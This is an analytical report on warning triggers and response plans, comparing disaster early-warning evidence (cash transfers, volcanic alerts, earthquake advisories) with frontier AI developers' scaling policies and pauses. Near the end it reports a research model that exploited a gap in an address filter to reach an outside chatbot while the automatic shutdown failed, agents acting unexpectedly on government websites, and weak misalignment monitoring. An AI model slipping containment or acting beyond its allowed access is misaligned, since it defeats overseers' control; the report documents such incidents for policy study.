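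A body that a trigger would restrain has an incentive to avoid setting it off. A country may investigate an outbreak slowly because reporting it could reduce trade and tourism. An AI developer that must pause when a model shows a dangerous ability can choose easier tests, try less hard to bring the ability out, or withhold evidence from automated evaluators. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies resist written triggers because the triggers expose trade-offs and reduce managers' freedom. Companies that help choose which scenarios to prepare for may also leave out plausible threats, while a regulator may add scenarios that would expand its powers.

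People who gain or lose from the result should not be the ones who measure the risk. Where that is impossible, because only the developer has access to the model, outsiders can repeat some of the tests. The rule should also name the data source in advance.

### Exchanging response plans beforehand

Even honest decisions can fail if each organisation is waiting for another. Suppose an AI model copies itself onto rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut them down, the cloud company plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to ask the developer for advice. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if all three are followed, nobody shuts the computers down.

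Mengesha argues that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies should show each other such plans before a crisis. Each organisation would file a dated plan, in a standard form, with a public registry. The plan would set out what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, why the trigger calls for that response, and what resources it had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios.

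One argument for a registry comes from experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about how others will respond has a similar effect on cooperation over AI safety. A registry would reduce that uncertainty even if the organisations still disagreed about the probability of disaster. But competing companies have more to hide than players in a laboratory game, and rival governments may refuse to reveal their thresholds.

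Organisations might also file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Bonds would encourage organisations to write triggers that are almost never met, so whoever runs the registry would have to assess the triggers as well as the promised actions. Access to some plans would need to be restricted because they would reveal security weaknesses. Mengesha proposes starting within one country, or between two that already cooperate, with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. An exercise using the runaway model scenario would quickly show that all three organisations were waiting for each other.

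## Whether acting on warnings has worked for other hazards

Funders of a warning system will want to know whether acting early helped, even if every organisation followed its plan. Aid agencies have tested this in field trials, and volcanologists have checked how many eruptions followed a rise in the alert level. Japan's earthquake advisories are too new to judge by results, but they show how people behave when officials announce a small rise in the chance of a very large earthquake.

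### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a town evacuates 1,000 people because of a flood forecast, and nobody drowns. The evacuation may have saved fifty lives, or it may have saved none, either because the river never flooded or because the flood would have killed nobody. A river gauge can show whether the river flooded, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people if they had stayed. Judging whether the response worked is even harder when the response can stop the hazard itself. If police guard a stadium and no attack comes, the attackers may have given up, or there may never have been any.

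Researchers therefore look for similar people who faced the same danger without the early help. An agency that helps the worst-hit villages first may find them worse off afterwards than other villages, even if the help worked. Choosing at random which villages to help, before anyone knows where the damage will fall, avoids this problem. Comparing people who received early cash with people who received none tests whether the money helped. To test whether paying early helped, researchers compare them with people who received the same sum later.

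Few studies of emergency aid meet these conditions. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes. Only 31 were impact evaluations, and eight of those concerned the emergency phase. Agencies are reluctant to withhold aid from people in danger for the sake of an experiment, and researchers can't easily survey people before a disaster when they don't know where it will strike.

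### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) sent money to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, just before one of the country's longest and most severe floods in decades. Pople and colleagues evaluated the payments.

The scheme had separate triggers for readiness and payment, both using forecasts for one gauging station. Readiness required a chance above 50% that the river's flow would stay above 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days in a row. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, and WFP began phoning households on existing aid lists. Payment required a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. That forecast came on 11 July, and the first households received their money on 14 July, three days before the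 predicted peak at the station. Each got 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. After the 2019 floods, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

The comparison group came from an administrative accident. WFP had time to arrange payments through only one company, bKash, the largest of Bangladesh's 16 digital wallet providers. Households on the same lists got nothing if they used another provider or their bKash account was inactive. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded:

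| Outcome | Excluded households | Difference for selected households |
|---|---|---|
| Took some action to prepare | 53% | +5.3 points |
| Evacuated household members | 30% | +3.7 points |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | +4.1 points |
| Lost poultry | 61% | −3.6 points |
| Average area of crops lost | About 630 m² | About −100 m² |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +3 points |
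| Borrowed money | 70% | −2.8 points |

Most of these effects are small, as one might expect when the payment covered two weeks of food and the flood lasted over a month. Among households that borrowed, the payment didn't clearly change the amount they borrowed or the interest rate. It also didn't clearly improve adults' diets at that point.

A much larger effect appeared in a second survey, five months after the flood. Among excluded households, 29% recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, and selected households were 52% less likely to report this. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate relies on memory and has changed between versions of the study. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, a summary of the 2021 version, gives 36% instead of 52%.

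The second survey also found much better diets among adults in selected households, although the first had found no clear difference. The earlier gaps in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed because both had improved in excluded households. The second survey left out areas where WFP had since paid flood victims, and those areas may have been the worst affected.

People with a working bKash account might have coped better anyway. The two groups had similar housing, education and phone use, and satellite images showed similar flooding, but nobody had surveyed them before the flood. Excluded households were also slightly less likely to answer the survey. When the researchers allowed for this under unfavourable assumptions, the effects on children's meals and lost assets remained statistically significant, but those on preparation and life satisfaction did not.

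Receiving the money may also have alerted households that a serious flood was coming. Only 60% of excluded households said they had received an early warning, and selected households were 5% more likely to say so. If part of the benefit came from this warning, a text message could have provided that part for much less money.

The study's main limitation is that it compares cash with no cash. The researchers had planned a comparison with households paid after the flood, but abandoned it when they learned that WFP had chosen those households differently. Instead, they compared households by how long before the local flood peak they were paid. Each extra day raised an index of adult diet by 0.005 standard deviations, so a whole week would add only 0.035. The effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The 2024 abstract included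 the claim that acting one day earlier near the peak improved welfare, but the abstract of the published version, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), *The importance of being early*, does not.

### Early payment compared with later payment

Several randomised trials have since compared early and later payments directly:

| Place and hazard | Early payment | Later payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
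| Nepal, floods in 2022 | From two days after the peak | About six weeks after the peak | Better diets at first, no clear difference later |
| Bangladesh, floods in 2024 | From two days before the peak | About a month after the peak | Less hardship and borrowing at first, little difference later |
| North-east Nigeria, floods | Before the flood | After the flood | More preparation and investment, no clear effect on spending |
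| Niger, drought | Before the lean season | During the lean season | Better off before and during the lean season, no difference afterwards |

The trials in Nepal and Bangladesh were the largest. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to different payment dates. All households in a country got the same sum, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. A few weeks after the early payments, households that had received them scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet than those still waiting. They also scored 6.8% lower on an index of desperate measures such as skipping meals, and were less depressed and more satisfied with life. In Bangladesh, they had saved 37% more and borrowed 17% less.

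Most of the differences disappeared once the other households had been paid too. Christian and colleagues call this an overall gain, because the early group was better off for several weeks and never fell behind. That is reasonable, though the gain was mostly a month of less hardship, not a lasting escape from poverty. A third group in Bangladesh, paid two months after the flood, helped to show that the differences hadn't disappeared just because the effect of the early money had faded. Six weeks after being paid, the early group was still eating better than households that hadn't yet received money.

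In Nepal, money began to arrive two days after the flood peaked, and only about 46% of the early group had it within three days. Yet WFP reported that, three to four weeks after the flood, 25% fewer households in the early group were borrowing food. An agency could obtain some of these benefits without a forecast, and with little risk of a false alarm, by preparing its lists and payment accounts in advance and paying as soon as a gauge confirmed the flood. It would need a forecast to help people move their animals or buy food before the water arrived.

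In a Nigerian trial, the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (2023) compared 725 households paid before a flood with 725 paid afterwards. The households paid early took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and resorted less to harmful ways of coping. Their spending on food and other goods was not significantly different.

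Droughts develop slowly, so payments can be made months ahead instead of days. In 2021 Niger's government used satellite data to start payments three months before the usual lean season, according to the Red Cross's Climate Centre. *The Earlier the Better* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) found that large early payments there improved people's welfare more than the usual payments during the lean season. The early payments also tended to have larger effects than smaller sums spread over the year. They changed when people borrowed but had no visible effect on how people made a living, and nine months after the lean season the groups were equally well off.

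Cash given before a disaster doesn't always help the average recipient. *Impacts of Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* reports that a randomised trial among Mongolian herders during an extreme winter found no overall effect on livestock, income, investment or consumption, though herders who had been poorer beforehand did benefit. RWI, a German economic research institute, summarises the trial mainly as evidence of "significant benefits for poorer households", so someone who reads only the summary could overestimate how well the transfers worked overall.

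Literature reviews find that acting early can provide short-term relief. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) finds strong evidence that it reduces hardship, and in many cases helps people protect themselves before the worst arrives. Anticipation Hub's summary of their work, *Acting early but to what end*, adds that the effects depend mainly on how severe the shock is, how the aid is designed and whether people can use it in time. Anticipation Hub also reports that better food consumption was the most consistent result in a separate review of 16 studies, but some of those studies only made simple comparisons after the event.

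These trials don't show whether a forecast trigger is worth having, because they don't measure how much is lost when the forecast is wrong. Christian and colleagues chose all their recipients before the flood, including those who were paid later. In practice, an agency that waits can send more of its money to places that flooded. Suppose early payment is worth 20% more to a flooded household than later payment. If a quarter of early payments go to households that stay dry, 100 early payments do as much for flood victims as 90 later ones (75 × 1.2). Early payment does more for them only if fewer than about one in six payments goes to a dry household. This assumes that all later payments reach flood victims and ignores any good the money does for poor families who stay dry, so the real limit is probably higher.

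### How often volcanic alert levels rise in time

A payment can help even if it arrives a few days late, but an evacuation can't. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, examined 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until it ended:

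| What scientists did with the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised it | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count the cases in the last two rows as appropriate, which gives a success rate of 19%. The rate was about 30% for larger eruptions, which tend to have longer and stronger warning signs. Small bursts of steam and ash may happen without any warning signs.

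Better equipment also seems to help. Scientists raised the level appropriately for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers plus ground-movement and gas measurements. However, the researchers used recent information about equipment, so some volcanoes may have had fewer instruments when they erupted.

The success rate rises to 55% when measured by alert instead of by eruption. A third of all alerts were for unrest that died down without an eruption. Winson and colleagues treat these as appropriate because the unrest was real, though a family that had left its farm for a month might call them false alarms. If we count them as false alarms and exclude alerts issued after an eruption began, about 100 alerts remain, and an eruption followed roughly four in ten of them. That precision is quite high for a dangerous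 and fairly rare event, and the hit rate of about 20% was the bigger weakness.

Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise alert levels more freely, because missed and late alerts outnumbered premature ones by 151 to 5. The five exclude nearly 60 alerts for unrest that did not lead to an eruption. Even with those included, missed and late alerts were more than twice as common as alerts that no eruption followed.

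#### Should an alert level contain a forecast?

The volcanologist Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, objects to that advice. A volcano changes continuously, and in Papale's view the only reason to divide its condition into levels is to attach actions to them. Scientists who raise the level are therefore deciding whether to close a road or evacuate a town, which is a political decision. Many scales make this worse by using vague terms such as "elevated" or "increased likelihood", which leave scientists to decide what qualifies, knowing the consequences of their decision.

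There is some evidence that scientists take the consequences into account. Winson and colleagues report that in 2013 Indonesian scientists didn't raise the Sinabung volcano's alert to the highest level even when ash columns reached 7–10 km, because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited until the lava dome was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the danger. This may have been sensible, but anyone who took the alert level as a measure of volcanic activity would have misread it.

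Papale wants scientists to publish the probability of an eruption, with its uncertainty, and elected or appointed officials to set the probabilities at which they will act. In a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples, one group invented the signals of a restless volcano and another used them to estimate each day the probability of an eruption within a week. The exercise showed that scientists can produce such forecasts during a crisis, but it couldn't test whether the probabilities were calibrated because the volcano's activity was simulated. Papale also accepts that simple alert levels work well for warning aircraft about ash, where speed is crucial, and for other cases in which precautions are cheap. Many observatories would need to recruit statisticians before they could produce probabilities as well.

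New Zealand's Whakaari/White Island shows what can go wrong when an alert level measures volcanic activity but is not tied to an action. Scientists raised the level from 1 to 2, the highest for a volcano that is not erupting, three weeks before it erupted in December 2019. Tours were still running at level 2, and the eruption killed 22 of the 47 people on the island. By Winson and colleagues' method, this eruption would count as a success because the level had been raised beforehand.

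For a published probability to stop the tours, somebody with power over access to the island would also have needed a rule, such as cancelling visits when the chance of an eruption that day exceeded a certain figure. At a volcano where tourists stand beside the crater, that figure would have to be very low. If an eruption would kill half the people present, a 1-in-1,000 chance of one during a visit means a 1-in-2,000 chance of death for each visitor.

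### Japan's earthquake advisories

Japan has attached both probabilities and actions to its earthquake advisories. The Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, produces some of its largest earthquakes, sometimes in pairs. In 1854 two struck neighbouring parts of the trough about a day apart. Nobody can predict when the next will come, but the chance rises for a while after a strong earthquake nearby. The Japan Meteorological Agency therefore has two tiers of public notice:

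| Tier | Typical trigger | How often a magnitude 8 earthquake has followed within a week, worldwide | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ("attention") | A magnitude 7 earthquake in or near the zone | 6 times in 1,437 (0.4%) | Check supplies and escape routes, and continue normal life |
| Alert ("warning") | A magnitude 8 earthquake on the plate boundary | 7 times in 103 (7%) | Those who couldn't escape a tsunami in time should leave for a week |

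The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 off the island of Kyushu. The chance of a great earthquake in the following week rose from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in several hundred. No great earthquake followed, and the government ended its call for special caution a week later.

Many people took precautions beyond those in the advisory. Shoppers bought up bottled water and rice, and holidaymakers cancelled hotel bookings in midsummer. The resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches, a railway company slowed some bullet trains, and the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, called off a trip to Central Asia. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that the advisory could cost almost ¥200 billion (about $1.3 billion) in lost travel spending.

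Whether that was too much depends on how many lives the advisory could have saved. The government's worst-case estimate for a great Nankai earthquake is 298,000 deaths. If better preparation would have prevented a tenth of them, the advisory saved about 125 lives on average (0.42% × 29,800), at ¥1.6 billion (roughly $11 million) per life. That is expensive but within the range that rich countries sometimes pay for safety. The calculation overstates the advisory's benefit, because most great earthquakes would kill fewer people than the worst case. On the other hand, much of the cost came from holidays that people cancelled without the government asking them to.

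Local officials had little guidance on whether to close a beach or hold a festival during an advisory, so in August 2025 the government revised its guidelines for municipalities and businesses to help more with such decisions. The following month, a government committee replaced its estimate of about an 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years with two ranges from different methods, "60% to 90% or more" and 20–50%. If the risk is spread evenly over the 30 years, the normal weekly chance is between about 0.014% and 0.15%. A 0.4% chance after a magnitude 7 earthquake is then about three to thirty times the normal level. Telling the public the 0.4% figure would be more useful than saying the risk is "several times higher than usual".

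Japan has a separate advisory for the coast off Hokkaido and north-eastern Honshu, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake came two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. The agency first used it after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori on 8 December 2025. It put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the next week at about 1%, compared with 0.1% normally. It again asked people to prepare without leaving home, and no earthquake of that size occurred that week.

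Neither outcome is much evidence of the quality of the advisories. If great earthquakes follow at the worldwide frequency, about 239 of every 240 Nankai advisories will end without one. The system can last only if people accept this, so it matters a great deal whether false alarms make them ignore later advisories.

### Do false alarms stop people responding?

Roulston and Smith assumed in their model of warnings that people comply less as false alarms become more common. Studies of American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, give conflicting evidence on whether people respond this way.

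The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They controlled for many other differences between tornadoes but couldn't observe how people responded to the warnings, so something else about those places might explain part of the result.

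Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, even though their impressions of the false alarm record didn't match the real one. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues ran larger surveys, covering 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, and found no link between a county's false alarms and how people responded. Residents who believed false alarms were common even said they were more likely to take shelter.

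Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened the state in 1996 but came ashore elsewhere. The false alarm from Bertha had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran, even though evacuating is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement.

Laboratory experiments can vary the false alarm rate alone. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. A modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of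 freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. If only large differences in false alarms affect behaviour, as in the salt experiment, a study will find an effect when it compares very different places and miss it when the places are similar. That could be why a nationwide study of casualties found an effect and surveys within a single region did not. People also judge false alarms differently from forecasters. A tornado that passes five miles away counts as a false alarm in a forecaster's records but may convince a family that the warning was right. What people tell an interviewer they would do can also differ from what they do when a real warning comes in the middle of the night.

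The kind of explanation people get probably matters too. South Carolina residents could see on television that the storms were real and had turned away. This fits Mackie's evidence that people keep responding when they understand why a false alarm happened, and the salt experiment, in which giving probabilities helped. A Japanese family told that there is a 1-in-240 chance of disaster has no reason to feel misled when the week passes quietly. The advisory left it to the family to decide what to do, and the family may still decide that such a small chance isn't worth cancelling a holiday for.

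## Response levels in AI developers' policies and in law

AI developers' policies rely mainly on capability triggers, which depend on what a model can do. Developers want to prepare before a first disaster, whereas Japan's advisories begin only after instruments have recorded an earthquake. The best-known policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three are voluntary, and each company writes its own triggers, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

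### From test result to safeguard

Take the danger that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. These versions of the three policies handle it in similar steps:

| Step | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "High": the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat | "Critical capability level": the model can help people with limited resources do severe harm |
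| Test | No fixed list; the company weighs all its evidence | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | "Early warning" tests |
| Safety margin | No set figure | A high automated score leads to closer study or to treating the model as High | An alert threshold below the critical level |
| Safeguards | Filters on dangerous content, checks on users, protection against theft of the model | Protection against misuse and theft before release | Protection against theft, and a written safety case before release |
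| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model that can break into well-protected computers by itself, for example, could do damage from inside the laboratory.

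Anthropic's thresholds have become harder for outsiders to check. Its 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, because Anthropic can't yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. An argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but Anthropic acknowledges that readers can disagree about whether the same argument is strong enough.

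Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already create.

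### Forecasts inside capability triggers

How early a developer must start preparing safeguards depends on how fast it expects its models to improve. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to prepare its safeguards. It should start preparing when a model scores 80 − 5 × (3 + 2) = 55. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, a model that scores just under 55 on one test will score almost 85 on the next, and will have been dangerous for about two weeks.

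Anthropic's first policy called for a numerical margin of this kind, a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. The current policy contains an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five months.

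Anthropic (2026) explains in its notes on the policy's history that by October 2024 its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it. The company replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. Anthropic considered the risk small while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

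Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work more like the readiness stage of a typhoon plan. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Neither step required it to withhold the model.

#### A trigger for automated research

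Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research also involves a forecast. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat it as met if it "observes or expects" AI progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

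METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which is very close to this threshold, and the estimate's plausible range extends well above and below it. Whether the trigger has been met may therefore depend on who makes the estimate and what they count as the normal pace.

Anthropic narrowed this trigger in July 2026. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate because other sources of improvement were running out, but AI systems doing research kept it at the usual rate. The threshold would not be met, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at that rate, whereas it wants to catch the start of a rapid acceleration. The company admits that this starting point has been difficult to define.

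#### The EU's duty to forecast

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

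Such an estimate could show whether a developer is preparing early enough. If a company gives a 60% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and needs nine months to build the safeguards, a regulator can ask whether it has begun. But the code doesn't require action at any particular probability. The EU could turn the estimate into a forecast trigger by requiring developers to start work on safeguards once there was, say, a 10% chance that a model would reach the next tier before the safeguards were ready.

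### What became of the commitment to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original 2023 policy said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

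Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic's argument is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It now commits itself to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have passed the automated research threshold:

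- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

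Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be under most pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this leaves the decision entirely to its judgement.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Anthropic (2026) emphasised greater openness when it announced the new version. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and grades itself against a published list of safety goals. Outsiders can now learn more about the company's reasoning, but they have less basis for predicting when it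 would pause.

OpenAI has also loosened its conditions. It originally ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The April 2025 version of its framework allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable protections, and to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

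METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the policies share. Exceptions for competition can make those conditions ineffective across the industry. If each of two companies is allowed to continue because the other is continuing, both can pass a danger threshold without having to stop.

### Safeguards introduced as a precaution

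Anthropic first used its third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model passed the biological weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one small trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet.

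The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. In research before the launch, an early version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. By January 2026, Anthropic had a design that increased computing needs by about 1%.

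Eight days before it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic removed a requirement to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it gives outsiders reason to doubt the standard.

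Later evidence did not settle whether the biological safeguards had been necessary. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the results were compatible with AI having any effect from modestly reducing success to more than doubling it. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released more capable models, so the trial was of limited use in deciding what safeguards those models needed.

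On 17 July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, it had forecast that its upcoming models would reach this level, which gave it time to prepare. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though any new model could pose a high risk.

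These decisions make sense under the cost-loss rule, because a false alarm here means some wasted computing and a few annoyed biologists.

Developers have been more selective about which measures they apply when the full response would be demanding. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the company's earlier threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. As a precaution, it took one of the less demanding measures available and published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

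#### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI thought that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had paused some training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New monitoring was expected to use about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

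On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating led OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards and caused some delay, but it did not prevent a public release. By 10 September, GPT-6 Astra was one of the four models making forecasts for AIRO.

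### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the filter controlling which internet addresses it could look up. It used the gap to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the response:

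- The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
- A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
- The automatic shutdown failed.
- Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the repaired system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Training resumed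 on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

No published threshold required the wider pause, so nobody could have predicted how serious an incident would have to be to trigger it. The conditions for ending the pause were clearer, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a new halt system that lets staff stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene, and that also stops the output if the halt system itself breaks down. If someone had used it as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the run would have ended in less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. But the system can't make up for a missed alert or a manager who hesitates, because the 35 seconds start only after the decision.

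Incidents can also reveal dangers that capability tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI then used those failures to design new tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the pause was announced, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Without that documentation, training would stop by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

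### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

A trigger based on a developer's own assessment works only if the developer notices when the risk rises. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". METR examined that assessment in a review published on 20 October.

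METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had seen examples, withheld from the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

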